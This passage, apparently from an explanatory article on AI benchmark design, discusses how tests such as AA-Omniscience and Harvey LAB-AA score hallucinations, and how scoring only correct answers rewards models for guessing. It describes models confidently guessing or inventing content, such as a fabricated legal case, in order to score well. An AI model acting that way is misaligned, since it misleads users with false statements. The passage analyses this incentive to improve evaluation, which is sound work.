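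A model that follows stated penalties perfectly could still guess in ordinary conversations, where users rarely state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are more realistic in this respect. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, but test designers would first have to decide how to score different harms. Using both kinds of test would show whether a model can control its guessing and what it does by default.

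### Tests without search

Because AA-Omniscience gives models no search tool, it may penalize errors that users of products with search would rarely see. Jackson and colleagues reply that models also need stored knowledge to search well, for example to recognize what an acronym in a question refers to.

Kalai and colleagues reply that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search fails to settle a question, a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing. This is a good reason to penalize errors in tests that allow search too.

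Some tests that let models use tools already penalize false statements. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs outside its index, a model scores zero on a task if its work contains any material hallucination. This penalizes adding an invented case to an otherwise good document. But submitting nothing would presumably also score zero, so the test doesn't reward admitting failure over guessing. To do that, it would have to score a hallucination lower than an admitted failure.
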